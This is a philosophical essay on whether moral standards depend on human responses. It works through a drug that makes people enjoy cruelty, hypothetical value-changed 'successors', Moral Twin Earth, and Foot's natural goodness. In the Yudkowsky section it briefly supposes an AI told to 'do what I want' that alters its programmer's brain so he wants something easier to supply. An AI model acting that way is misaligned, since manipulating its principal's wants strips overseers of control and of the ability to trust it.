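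An idealised account uses the responses that people would have if they were better informed, more rational or more imaginative. What it implies about 2110 depends on how the drug works. If people approve of the kicking only because the drug stops them from taking in what the dog feels, they would disapprove again once they fully imagined its pain. The kicking would then be wrong, and releasing the drug would merely hide this from everyone. But the drug might instead change what people ultimately want, so that they imagine the dog's pain perfectly and enjoy it all the more. Idealising these people wouldn't remove their approval. If theirs are the responses that count, the kicking isn't wrong, and after 2100 there are no grounds for objecting to the change either.

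Theorists can avoid this result by requiring the ideal judge to be benevolent as well as informed. A perfectly benevolent observer would condemn the kicking in any year, and would condemn the drug for causing it. But these verdicts depend mostly on the judge's benevolence, so the theorist needs some reason for building benevolence into the ideal instead of malice. If the reason is that benevolent judges get morality right, the theorist has fallen back on the trick with the square-detector. Vallentyne also notes that ordinary people are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly benevolent, so it isn't clear why the responses of someone who is both should matter to them.

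Koons doubts that idealising would produce a single verdict even among undrugged humans. He imagines one person who is committed to animal rights and another who is not. Even if both had full knowledge and full imaginative acquaintance, the first might still condemn the painless killing of animals for food while the second did not, because their earlier moral commitments have shaped what they are disposed to feel. He calls the belief that people have a neutral set of dispositions underneath their upbringing "the myth of the innocent disposition". *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) discusses how these theories should handle responses that do not converge. Convergence is even less likely with successors, whose dispositions might differ from ours before any upbringing.

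The drug makes people worse by the standards of nearly everyone alive today, but successors might instead seem to correct human values. Suppose that successors think it wrong to favour one's own children over the children of strangers, and that most humans would still approve of this favouritism however much they learned and imagined. The unfixed account implies that favouring one's own children becomes wrong once the successors have replaced us but was not wrong while humans did it, so the successors would have changed morality without correcting anyone. The account fixed to present responses implies that they are as mistaken as the crowd around the dog. An account that idealises present humans implies that successors can correct us about anything we have failed to learn or imagine, but not about favouritism, because no amount of learning and imagining would change most people's minds about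 it.

### Vallentyne's argument that fixed accounts are objectivist

Fixed accounts imply what most people want to say about the dog. Vallentyne argues that they do so because they are no longer response-dependent in any interesting sense.

People who disapprove of an action must be responding to some feature of it, because otherwise its wrongness would not depend on what the action was like. We can call the feature that people today respond to F. F may be a long list of alternatives, such as inflicting pain, breaking an agreement, or deceiving someone. On an unfixed account, people at different times disapprove of different features, so an action can have F without being wrong, or be wrong without having F. On a fixed account, the theorist has settled in advance whose responses count, under what conditions, and even which laws of nature govern those responses, so an action in any year or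 possible world is wrong exactly when it has F. Vallentyne counts attributes that go together in every possible case as one attribute, so he concludes that wrongness is F, and people can inflict pain or break agreements whether or not anyone disapproves.

Vallentyne compares this to water. People can explain what they mean by "water" by pointing to the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers. This picks out H2O, which would still be water in a world where nobody drank it and something else flowed in the rivers. Present disapproval picks out F in the same way, and F is still there in the street in 2110 when nobody disapproves of it. Our responses help explain how the word "wrong" gets its meaning, but they are not part of wrongness. Lewis described his theory as subjective, but if Vallentyne is right, a theory like Lewis's that fixes the responses may just be another way of picking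 out the objective moral attributes that realists believe in.

Vallentyne acknowledges that his conclusion depends on his view of attributes. Others distinguish the property of being right from the properties that make actions right. Kauppinen supports this distinction by pointing out that a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both understand the word "wrong" and still disagree about which actions are wrong, which would be odd if the word just named some list of natural features. Spencer Smith's *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* (2024) also opposes identifying response-dependent properties with their grounds.

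This dispute has little effect on the case of the dog, because the kicking is wrong in 2110 whether wrongness is F or merely always accompanies F. On either view, only the responses of present people explain why "wrong" picks out F instead of some other list. This makes fixed accounts less objective than they first appear, because someone could have chosen other people's responses instead.

### Successors can fix the standard too

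Lewis considered taking "values" to refer to what we are *actually* disposed to value. Seasickness and petty sleaze would then not have been values even if we had been disposed to value them. But he wrote that this seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it. We could no longer truly say that sleaze would have been good if we had valued it, but people who valued sleaze could still have applied the same theory, just as carefully, and called sleaze good.

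In the street in 2110, that possibility has come true. A philosopher in the crowd writes a fixed account of wrongness based on the responses of people in 2110. It implies that kicking dogs for fun isn't wrong and never was, that people who punished it before 2100 were mistaken, and that the drug changed things for the better. People in each period condemn the other period by a standard of the same form. Vallentyne writes in a note that "wrong" works on such accounts like "I" or "here", so the same sentence expresses different propositions depending on who says it and when. People in one period therefore don't contradict people in the other when they call the kicking wrong and the others deny it. Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in his account of the word "right", accept that beings with different values would be talking about different things.

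Michael Smith noticed this symmetry in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), from the same symposium as Lewis's paper. A man who cares about justice may dislike the version of himself in another possible world who cares only for himself. But that version dislikes him for not caring only for himself, and each attitude looks peculiar beside the other. Smith compares this to a resident of Leningrad who dislikes Berliners for loving Berlin. The dislike may be real, but the Berliners have made no mistake, so disapproval would be out of place. Smith also admits to disliking people who constantly grin, and says he would readily consider getting rid of this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive. If the objection to cruelty is a dislike of the same kind, then the drug is a method of getting rid of it, and a bored population might have a motive to take it.

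Smith concluded that moral disapproval makes sense only if the other person has made a mistake, and he looked for that mistake in the person's reasoning. On his version of the theory, an action is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that anyone who can relieve another's pain has some reason to do so. If that principle is valid, the crowd is reasoning badly, and any successor who ignored the dog's pain would be too. Smith conceded that if there are no such principles, all judgements that an action is right are, strictly speaking, false. His proposal breaks the symmetry, but only by relying on a standard that holds for every reasoner, whatever their responses.

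Vallentyne mentions, but does not pursue, a simpler way to break it. Theorists could give authority to the people who first used the word "wrong" and tie all later uses to *their* responses, much as a name keeps referring to the person who first received it. People in 2110 inherited the word from us, so they would be speaking falsely when they call the kicking permissible. But we inherited the word too, and the first people to use a word like it may have approved of slavery or of killing captives. If their responses settle what is wrong, we may be the ones who are mistaken. The proposal also gives the first users authority only because they came first.

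### Ovals and brownies

The philosopher Stephen Yablo drew a distinction that clarifies the role of responses in fixed accounts. He defined a thing in any possible situation as oval if its shape would look egg-shaped to him, given his actual, undisturbed eyesight. This class of shapes has no special importance in geometry. Someone who knew enough about mathematics and human vision could write out the exact condition for being oval, but it would be complicated and, to a mathematician, arbitrary. People group these shapes together only because of how they look to human eyes.

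*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* contrasts being sweet with being oval. Sweetness is response-dependent, which means that what is sweet varies with our responses. If our taste were different, brownies would not be sweet. Being oval is response-*enabled*, which means that our responses enable us to pick out the property, but it does not vary with them. If our eyesight made eggs look square, they would still be oval because their shape would not have changed.

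The paper proposes that wrongness is response-enabled. Most people accept that brownies might not be delicious if our tastes were different, but they reject the claim that torture for pleasure might not be wrong if our moral sentiments were different. In research the paper cites, young children made a similar distinction. They were likely to say that a boy could wear a dress to school if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. If wrongness is like being oval, kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, and our horror lets us notice what such acts have in common.

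Unlike Vallentyne's argument, this view explains why emotions matter so much to moral judgement even though they don't make acts wrong. It also implies that a successor without our sentiments could learn which acts humans call wrong, and might even decide to avoid them, much as a creature could learn to sort ovals for human customers. But the successor's perspective on moral truth would be, in the paper's word, "parasitic" on ours, since nothing in its own experience would make those acts seem to belong together.

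The paper calls the result a robust moral realism because the features that make acts wrong do not depend on how anyone reacts. This realism is less robust than it sounds when we compare humans with successors, because the paper also accepts that nobody who lacks our sensibility has a reason to single out one of these complicated properties over another. People in 2110 pick out a different property, which is just as independent of their reactions as ours is of our own. A successor with sharper eyes could correct us about whether a particular stone is oval, and one with better information could correct us about whether a particular act is cruel. But if a successor said that we group the wrong acts together, it would on this view be recommending a different property, and our responses could not show that its property was better.

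### Blackburn on kicking dogs

Simon Blackburn would say it is a mistake to look for a fact about our responses that makes things wrong. As an expressivist, he thinks moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. On this view, someone who says that stealing is wrong expresses disapproval of stealing, and adding that this is *true* expresses the same disapproval again. Blackburn calls his project quasi-realism because he hopes to justify saying everything that realists ordinarily say about moral truth without believing in a moral reality.

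In a 1981 essay, Blackburn considered the claim "If we had different attitudes it would not be wrong to kick dogs". Critics assumed that anyone who bases morality on attitudes must accept it. Blackburn replied that the claim is itself a moral one. Anyone who makes it expresses the view that kicking dogs is wrong because of our reaction to it, which Blackburn finds absurd. Kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain. The same reply applies to the claim "it would be right if everyone approved". To assess it, you imagine the street in 2110 and judge the scene by the attitudes you have now. The dog is still in pain, so you still disapprove. The crowd's approval is part of the scene you are judging, and most people find that it makes things worse.

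*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* objects that this argument would prove too much. In the sense that interests a pastry chef, sugar makes brownies sweet, not anybody's reaction. By Blackburn's reasoning, brownies should then stay sweet if our taste changed, but people don't ordinarily think they would. An expressivist could reply that people have different attitudes to the two cases, since they don't mind if sweetness follows taste but mind very much if kicking dogs becomes acceptable whenever the public comes to enjoy it. This describes the difference correctly, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know what grounds it.

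The symmetry does not disappear either. An expressivist in 2110 can say that kicking dogs would be fine even if everyone disapproved, and would be expressing an attitude as steadily as Blackburn expresses his. *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, a review of Blackburn's book, suggests that if ethics reflects people's attitudes, then different attitudes will produce different ethics "each with an equal claim to truth". In the extreme case, it adds, this might show only that an ethic rivalling that of humans is possible in the abstract. An expressivist can refuse to grant the equal claim, because calling the crowd's ethic equally true would mean endorsing kicking dogs for fun, and nobody who disapproves of that will endorse it. Unlike the response-dependence theorist, the expressivist doesn't have to explain why one set of responses counts and another doesn't, because expressivists always judge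 by their own attitudes. This becomes a problem when people wonder whether their own attitudes might be wrong.

### Egan's objection and Blackburn's reply

On Blackburn's account, when he thinks that one of his moral opinions might be mistaken, he is thinking that he might give it up if he were better informed or more sensitive, mature, imaginative or coherent. He admires these qualities and knows that a lack of them leads other people to bad opinions. He wrote that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself.

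Egan argued that this account fails for a person's deepest values. *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) ends with the charge that quasi-realism "tells me that I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can". Bex-Priestley (2018) sets out the steps in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. A moral belief is stable if it would survive every change that the believer would regard as an improvement. Suppose that Caligula's beliefs and desires are perfectly coherent and that he aims only to cause as much suffering as possible. No change that he would welcome could remove his belief that torture is right, so the belief is stable. It is also false, so stable beliefs can be mistaken. But when Blackburn thinks that a belief of his own might be mistaken, he is thinking that some improvement might overturn it, and no improvement would overturn a stable belief. He can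 therefore think that Caligula's stable beliefs are mistaken but not that his own might be, which is the exemption he had called smug.

Blackburn replied in 2009 by separating two claims. The first is that a belief is true if nothing he could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a belief is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. He accepts only the second, and he says that Egan's argument needs the first. He can therefore allow that some real improvement would overturn one of his deepest convictions, even though he could never recognise it as an improvement.

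Bex-Priestley reports an objection from Sebastian Köhler and a reply from Michael Ridge. Köhler objected that Blackburn had not explained, as an expressivist is supposed to, what state of mind a person is in when they think "I might be stably mistaken". Ridge answered that the thought is coherent as long as the person isn't certain that the belief is stable, because one can expect a belief to survive and still admit that it might not. On his view, only someone completely certain of the belief's stability could not coherently think this, and that person would be smug under any metaethical theory.

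Bex-Priestley nevertheless thinks Egan was right about the logic. Even a modest expressivist who isn't sure that any of her beliefs are stable has to accept the conditional "if my judgement is stable, it is true", which a realist can deny. Bex-Priestley doesn't regard this as a defect, because expressivists can still doubt each of their moral beliefs and only have to trust that they could in principle correct any mistake they make. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, also thinks the worry about smugness can be eased, by asking what humility requires in moral conversation. The quasi-realist can show as much humility in a disagreement as he expects from the other side.

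Suppose people today discovered that someone had put the drug in the water thousands of years ago, and that the human horror of cruelty dates from then. A realist could fear that the drug had permanently cut humanity off from the moral truth, and that no amount of reflection would recover it. Bex-Priestley's expressivist could wonder whether her horror would survive more information and imagination, but she could not think that it would survive every change in herself that she would welcome and still be an error. Bex-Priestley considers this an advantage, since a person who seriously believed that Caligula was as likely to be right as anyone else could hardly go on making moral judgements.

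But welcoming each change is a poor test of improvement if people change a little at a time. Bex-Priestley follows Ridge in counting a change as an improvement if the person endorses it when it happens. A small first dose of the drug might only make people less squeamish, which many would welcome. It would also make a second dose slightly more acceptable, and the series could end with the crowd around the dog. If such a series is possible, the disapproval of cruelty is not stable in the required sense, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the disapproval might therefore be mistaken. An expressivist can condemn the series as corruption, but she would be judging it by the attitudes she has at the start, and she would praise it once she had the attitudes it produces.

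The successors who think it wrong to favour one's own children test Blackburn's reply in the opposite direction. If they reached their view through wider knowledge and a fuller grasp of other people's lives, an expressivist who admires those things has reason to defer to them, even on a matter this deep. But if no change that humans would welcome could bring humans to agree with the successors, humans must, by Bex-Priestley's conditional, think the successors wrong. Under Blackburn's distinction, they can suppose that *some* successor might have improved on human values in a way that humans can't recognise. They could not say this about any particular successor, because saying it would be recognising the improvement.

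## Would humans and their successors mean the same thing by "better"?

Humans and successors who argue about whether parents may favour their own children may not be arguing about the same question, even if they seem to be. Suppose that in 2300 a successor says "We improved" and a human replies "You got worse." If successors use "better" for one property and humans for another, both remarks could be true. Likewise, on a fixed account, people before and after the cruelty drug don't contradict each other when one side calls kicking dogs wrong and the other denies it.

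Whether this could happen depends on what makes a word name one property rather than another.

### Boyd on what "good" refers to

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O, because water kept causing them to say things that were mostly true of it. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, generalizes from cases like this. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property then *regulates* the use of the word. The mechanisms include rough tests that work in easy cases, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. Speakers can be badly wrong about a property and still refer to it, as Newton's followers referred to mass despite their mistakes about space and time.

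Boyd then proposes that the things that satisfy human needs regulate how we use the word "good". Humans have medical needs and probably also needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. The things that satisfy these needs tend to occur together. They support one another, and arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and education help sustain them. Boyd compares this cluster to health, which also consists of many mutually supporting conditions. On his view, moral goodness *is* the cluster together with the mechanisms that unify it, and an action is good to the extent that it fosters them. He offers this to illustrate how a naturalist could be a moral realist and doesn't claim to have proved it.

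One worry is that people have called many other things good or right, including the absolute rule of kings. Boyd replies that the doctrine of divine right was useful to kings only because talk of rights elsewhere had some real connection with what ordinary people need. So successors who call strange things good don't necessarily mean something different by the word. They might just be mistaken, as believers in divine right were.

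The successors' word would refer to something else if different needs regulated its use. Everything in Boyd's cluster satisfies a human need. Successors who needed solitude as much as humans need friendship would correct one another's use of "good" by what helped or harmed solitary creatures, and eventually the word would refer to a different cluster. Boyd accepts that nonhuman thinkers could understand all the facts about moral goodness and still have no reason to act on them.

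A later addition to Boyd's theory matters if successors descend from humans gradually. A biological species can remain the same species while its typical features change over generations, and Boyd suggests that the properties in the moral cluster can likewise change while "good" keeps its definition. A human today who calls friendship good and a successor who calls solitude good might then be talking about two stages of the same thing, and each could be right about their own stage. But that wouldn't settle whether the change was an improvement, which requires ranking the stages. Boyd also expects some borderline cases to have no answer, much as there is no exact moment when one species becomes two.

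### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published the best-known objection to this account. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid the inhabitants call "water". It looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Visitors from Earth who discovered the chemistry would report that "water" on Twin Earth means XYZ. An Earthling who says "Water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling who says "Water is not H2O" are both right, and they don't disagree.

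Horgan and Timmons imagine Moral Twin Earth, which has the same geography as Earth and much the same people. The twins use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, persons and institutions, just as Earthlings do, but different properties regulate their use of these words. On Earth, Horgan and Timmons suppose, these are properties that a consequentialist theory describes, according to which, roughly, the right act is the one with the best results. On Moral Twin Earth, they are properties that a deontological theory describes, according to which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Horgan and Timmons suggest that the difference comes partly from temperament, since the twins might feel guilt more readily than humans do and sympathy less readily, so their example already concerns beings with a different psychology.

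An Earthling might say that it would be right for a sheriff to have an innocent man executed if that were the only way to prevent a riot that would kill ten people. A twin might say that it wouldn't be right. If moral words worked like "water", both would be speaking the truth about different properties. Horgan and Timmons think it far more natural to say that the two mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about what is right. They conclude that a moral word does not simply refer to whatever property regulates its use. According to Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think that any version of naturalist moral realism is hopeless if this objection applies to it.

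Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, add that the problem could also arise among humans. They don't believe that all humans would converge on one moral theory, and assume it only for the sake of argument. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick had both thought hard about whether governments may tax people to pay for welfare, and they still disagreed completely. If different standards regulate their moral words, the causal account implies that they weren't contradicting each other, which is very hard to believe.

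### Successors in place of the twins

Successors would inherit the word "better" from humans, whereas the twins' language has no historical connection with ours. But an inherited word can change its meaning. "Meat" once meant food of any kind, so a medieval cook who called bread meat was not contradicting a modern butcher who says it isn't. On Boyd's account, the meaning of "better" could change in the same way.

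Yet the human and the successor seem to have something to argue about, unlike the cook and the butcher. Horgan and Timmons prompt a similar reaction in their 1996 paper by replacing the twins with Martians, who come to Earth, learn human languages and live alongside humans. They think the two groups would surely translate each other's moral words and debate moral questions. Successors would probably live alongside humans too, at least for a while, and the two groups would have to make decisions together, perhaps including whether to give the next generation of human children the successors' psychology. If the successors say that this would be better and the humans say that it would be worse, telling them that they are both right because they mean different things by "better" would not help them decide.

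So the intuition still holds after the substitution, but only while the successors use "better" roughly as we do. If the word no longer affected what they chose, praised, taught or regretted, and they used it only to rank rocks by density, we would say its meaning had changed, whatever the word's history. The intuition therefore seems to depend on the word's role in guiding action. It is strong for successors who still deliberate and criticise one another but weakens as their practices become less like ours, so it is least useful for the most radical changes of psychology.

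Horgan and Timmons also argue that naturalists face a dilemma, and successors make it worse. If the detailed content of human morality fixes what "better" means, a being with a different morality can't have an opinion about what is better. Horgan and Timmons call this chauvinism, and compare it to identifying pain with a state of the human brain, which would imply that a Martian with a different kind of brain could never be in pain. Naturalists could instead let only platitudes fix the meaning, such as the principle that a wrong act is not permissible. But a great many properties fit the platitudes, so "better" would not refer to any one of them. One of the platitudes they mention is that right acts contribute in some way to *human* flourishing. Successors might not accept it, and without it even more properties would fit.

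### Replies to the argument

Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, argues that Moral Twin Earth poses no threat to naturalism. Dowell later classed him with philosophers who think that naturalism, or something close to it, can accommodate the intuition. Ordinary translation illustrates the general strategy. An interpreter translates the French *maire* as "mayor" even though French and American mayors have different powers, because the two offices have similar functions. Someone might likewise translate the twins' "right" as "right" because the words have similar functions, even if they refer to different properties.

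This explains why people would translate the successors' "better" as "better", but it does not show that the successor who says "We improved" contradicts the human who says "You got worse". Two people can use the word "mayor" correctly while talking about different officials. Copp's goal is also modest. He believes this kind of naturalism has difficulty explaining the normativity of moral claims, meaning their authority over what people do, and the dispute about the children is largely about that authority. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, answered that his efforts only made the difficulties plainer.

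Janice Dowell, in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014 draft, published in 2016), grants that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about what moral words mean. In Putnam's case, English speakers decline to apply their own word "water" to XYZ, but in the moral case they have to judge whether a word in an imaginary language, which they don't speak, means the same as one of theirs. Someone can be perfectly competent with "elm" without being able to tell which words in every possible language would translate it. Children learn moral words early, often from scraps of overheard speech, and Dowell thinks it implausible that this gives them the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

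Horgan and Timmons treat intuitions about meaning as fallible evidence, comparable to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. Dowell's reply works against that comparison, because a native English speaker's sense of grammar doesn't show what is grammatical in a language nobody has heard. It is less clear that the reply applies to successors who speak English. A human arguing with one would have plenty of evidence about how the successor used "better", and wouldn't be judging a distant language from a description.

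Even if Dowell is right, her argument protects Boyd's account from the objection but doesn't show that humans and their successors are talking about the same thing. On the kind of theory she defends, whether they can disagree depends at least partly on whether their words track the same property, so they could feel strongly that they disagree and be mistaken. If their words track different properties, "We improved" and "You got worse" could both be true.

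Some philosophers locate the conflict outside the meaning of moral words. The abstract of *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), by David Merli, proposes that moral judgements describe natural properties but that the last "ought" before action expresses an attitude. This would explain how humans and successors could correctly describe different properties and still clash when one group decides to alter the children and the other decides not to, but it doesn't settle the clash.

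Geoffrey Sayre-McCord tries to show how people with different moral theories could still be talking about the same thing. In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), he points out that people defer to chemists about what water is but not to any scientist about what goodness is. Instead, they revise their views of goodness as their moral theories change. He suggests that moral words refer to kinds that matter normatively, rather than kinds that matter for causal explanation. Humans and their successors might then both be trying to describe whatever the best normative theory would pick out, and at least one of them could be wrong, but only if they meant the same thing by "best".

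### Eklund's further question

Matti Eklund takes up this problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose members use their word "ought" to settle what to do, as we use ours, but whose word applies to different actions. We can write their concept as ought\*. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund, 2026), he restates the difficulty as a conflict for one person, who knows that she ought to do one thing and ought\* to do another, and can't do both.

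Suppose that humans ought to leave the children as they are and ought\* to alter them. Suppose also that humans and their successors both know this and agree about every consequence of altering the children. They still have to decide whether to alter them, so they seem to face a further question about which concept to use.

This question is hard to word neutrally. If they ask which concept they *ought* to use, the answer will probably favour ought, because the question already relies on that concept, and asking which they *ought\** to use will probably favour the rival in the same way. McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* describes the issue as whether our normative concepts are the best ones for the job, but "best" is also normative, and the successors may have their own version of it. Adding "really" or "objectively" doesn't help, because a successor can add "really\*". A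 purely descriptive question, such as which concept leads to longer lives, favours neither concept but leaves open whether longer lives should decide the matter.

Eklund's main target is a view he calls ardent realism. According to Drake's *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"* (2020), the view is motivated by the thought that "reality itself values certain ways of valuing and acting". An ardent realist will want to say that either the humans or the successors have the concept that reality favours. Eklund raises the problem that ardent realists seem unable to say this without using one of the two concepts, which either makes the answer trivial or changes the subject.

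Ardent realists could reply that rival concepts of this kind are impossible. If a word's role in settling what to do were enough to determine its reference, then any two words with the same role would apply to the same actions. A successor whose "ought" guided action exactly as ours does would mean the same thing by it, and if we disagreed, one of us would be mistaken. That would solve the problem of meaning for successors as well as twins. But ardent realists would need to explain how a role that very different creatures can share picks out a single property, and that depends on whether robust realism is true. They could also say that there is a fact about which concept to use, although nobody can express it, but it is hard to see how such a fact could guide anyone trying to choose.

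In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, Justin Clarke-Doane argues that the problem would remain even if everyone had all the relevant knowledge. He imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has both our normative knowledge and the twins', and must still decide which to consult. A community that had only the twins' kind might be right about everything it believed and yet do what we would call the wrong thing. He thinks this is practically as bad as having false normative beliefs. If he is right, showing that successors know what they call "better" would not by itself show that anyone should follow them.

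### Yudkowsky and the pebble sorters

Other philosophers accept the result that Horgan and Timmons find absurd. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several who would say that the twins and the Earthlings do not disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, reached a similar position about nonhuman minds in a 2008 series of blog posts that culminated in *The Meaning of Right*.

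Yudkowsky thinks that "right" names what human values point to, such as life, truth, fun, art and freedom, along with whatever else people would recognise on reflection. The philosopher Toby Ord had asked him whether "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky says no. He imagines someone programming an artificial intelligence to "do what I want", which it might do by altering the programmer's brain so that he wants something easier to supply. To avoid approving of this, Yudkowsky ties "should" to the values themselves. His account is fixed in the sense that changing what the programmer wants doesn't change what should be done.

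The fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* illustrates the position with a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles, a number divisible only by itself and one. A heap of 7 is correct, unlike a heap of 8. A heap of 1,957 might fool a pebble sorter for a long time, but it is incorrect because 1,957 is 19 times 103.

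Humans and pebble sorters don't disagree about heaps. As one reader commented under the post, a person can tell that 8 is incorrect without wanting to spend a lifetime making prime heaps. In Yudkowsky's view, the two groups don't disagree about what is right either. The pebble sorters could study humans, find out exactly what humans call right, and then go back to their pebbles. If our successors became pebble sorters, they could truthfully say "We improved" in their sense, since there would be more prime heaps, and we could truthfully say "You got worse" in ours. Yudkowsky would add that only our remark is about what is *better*, because he and his readers speak the human language.

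The theory leaves room for moral discovery. Pebble sorters who had always admired heaps of 1,957 could learn that they were wrong. But as on other fixed accounts, successors could not show humans that human values should be replaced as a whole. Yudkowsky argues in *Could Anything Be Right?* that nobody can escape this limit by starting from nothing, because a mind with no knowledge of morality would have no reason to expect one procedure to discover it rather than another. That is a good reply to anyone who demands a moral argument that would persuade an empty mind, but it doesn't establish that human values are the right starting point, since pebble sorters can't start from nothing either.

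One objection is that this is still relativism, since pebble sorters could fix the standard to their own values, as the philosopher in the drugged crowd did. Yudkowsky can answer that they would be talking about correctness, not rightness, and that what is right doesn't vary with who is speaking. His theory does imply this, but Eklund asks which of the two to be guided by. Yudkowsky can say only that we *should* choose rightness, and on his account of "should" this is close to saying that rightness is right. He might accept this answer, since he doesn't think there is a better one, but an ardent realist would not.

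The theory also has to specify whose values count as human. If "right" refers to each speaker's own values, Putnam and Nozick may mean different things by it when they argue about welfare. If it refers to values that all humans would share after enough reflection, the theory depends on the convergence that Horgan and Timmons doubt. And if humans would not converge, it is unclear which values a successor would have to differ from to mean something else by "right".

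The pebble example makes the view look more plausible than it is for most imaginable successors. Nobody feels any pressure to agree with a pebble sorter, because prime heaps have nothing to do with anything humans argue about. But successors who object to favouring one's own children would point to the strangers' children who went without, and many humans would feel some pressure to agree, even if they weren't persuaded. It would be odd to tell these successors that they had no view about right and wrong. Somewhere between them and the pebble sorters, the argument would stop being about the same subject, and Yudkowsky's theory puts that point at whatever limits human values happen to have.

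## If goodness is relative to a kind of creature, can a new kind be an improvement?

Yudkowsky ties "right" to what humans value, while followers of Aristotle tie goodness to what humans are, which may differ from what they value. On the Aristotelian view, an oak's roots are good if they do for the oak what roots do for oaks, and an oak with rotten roots is a poor one even if the gardener prefers it that way. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson base a theory of ethics on judgements of this sort. The theory's standard doesn't depend on anyone's responses, but it is relative to a kind of creature. It may therefore not apply to a successor with a different psychology, which may be a creature of another kind.

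### Good as a member of its kind

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a strange specimen on a distant reef. It has very short tentacles and a thin bell that spreads over it like an umbrella. If it were a cross jelly, a species the expert already knows, it would be badly deformed. Then the expert finds a reef full of similar animals and realises that the specimen is a healthy member of an unknown species, the "umbrella jelly". The expert had been judging it by the standard for a different species.

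The right standard comes from a description of how the species lives. The umbrella jelly, for example, has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs, which develop into polyps and then into adults. These statements describe the creature's form of life, which is how its life goes when nothing interrupts it. They aren't averages, since hardly any of the eggs develop and the average adult probably doesn't have exactly 144 tentacles. Anyone who knows the jelly's form of life can say that one with 143 tentacles is missing a tentacle. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism*, Foot and Thompson use an everyday concept of a species and are not trying to derive ethics from evolutionary biology.

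In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot extends this pattern to the human will. She tells of a Russian explorer who hired a man in the Malay Archipelago after promising never to photograph him. The explorer could have secretly taken a picture while the man slept, but he kept his word. Foot, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, argues that such trustworthiness is good because humans have few other ways of getting one another to do things, so much of what they need depends on being able to rely on promises. Someone who breaks a promise whenever it is convenient is therefore a defective human, much as a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is a defective wolf.

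The theory has an advantage over the response-dependent accounts on which the crowd of 2110 makes cruelty acceptable by enjoying it. If sympathy belongs to the human form of life, everyone in that crowd is defective, even if no one alive recognizes it.

Critics ask how Foot decides what belongs in her description of human life. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*, on the website Moral Apologetics, summarises the philosopher John Hare's objection that Foot includes the pursuit of justice but leaves out the desire for power over others, which is just as natural. Thompson accepts that the general theory does not settle such disputes. In one of Plato's dialogues, Callicles argues that ordinary justice is a convention that stunts people. He could accept everything in the jellyfish story and still insist that the just person is deformed. To answer him, Foot needs a detailed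 account of human life as well as the idea that goodness depends on a form of life.

Thompson also thinks humans have no idea what would count as virtue in intelligent Martians. "The mind goes blank at the approach of the question", he writes, just as it would if someone asked what good eyesight is in a Martian. He suggests Foot should accept that Callicles might be exactly right about Martians. Justice might have no place in their lives, even though they reason and use concepts as humans do.

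Perhaps a patient observer could learn what virtue is for Martians. Thompson holds that humans' own concept *human* does not come from observing members of the species, and *When is a concept a priori?* (2024) argues that his case for this is unsound. Whether or not he is right, humans would have to learn about Martian virtue from outside, as an expert learns about jellyfish. But even someone who knew everything about it couldn't rank Martians against humans. Someone who knows everything about hares and tortoises can say which hares are lame, but not whether the hare is a better animal than the tortoise.

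### Skidelsky's argument that moral enhancement defeats itself

In 2018 the philosopher Edward Skidelsky used this view of goodness to argue that moral enhancement defeats itself. Moral enhancement is the use of technical changes to make people kinder, say, or more trustworthy. Roughly, he argued that if such a change reached everyone, it would also change the standard that was supposed to show it was an improvement.

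In one of his examples, human strength increases with every generation. Someone who can lift 100 kilograms overhead is strong for a human today, but the same lift would become average and eventually feeble. Everyone would lift more than people do now, but nobody would be any stronger *for a member of their kind*.

The word "strong" does compare people with one another, but extra strength is still worth having when everyone has it. Someone who can lift a fallen beam off a child can save the child however strong the neighbours are. An Aristotelian should ask how much strength a human life calls for, not how people compare with their neighbours, because a form of life isn't an average. There is probably an upper limit, since people who broke everything they picked up would live badly, but it doesn't rise just because everyone gets stronger. Trustworthiness is even less a matter of comparison,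 since a kept promise is no less useful when everyone else keeps theirs.

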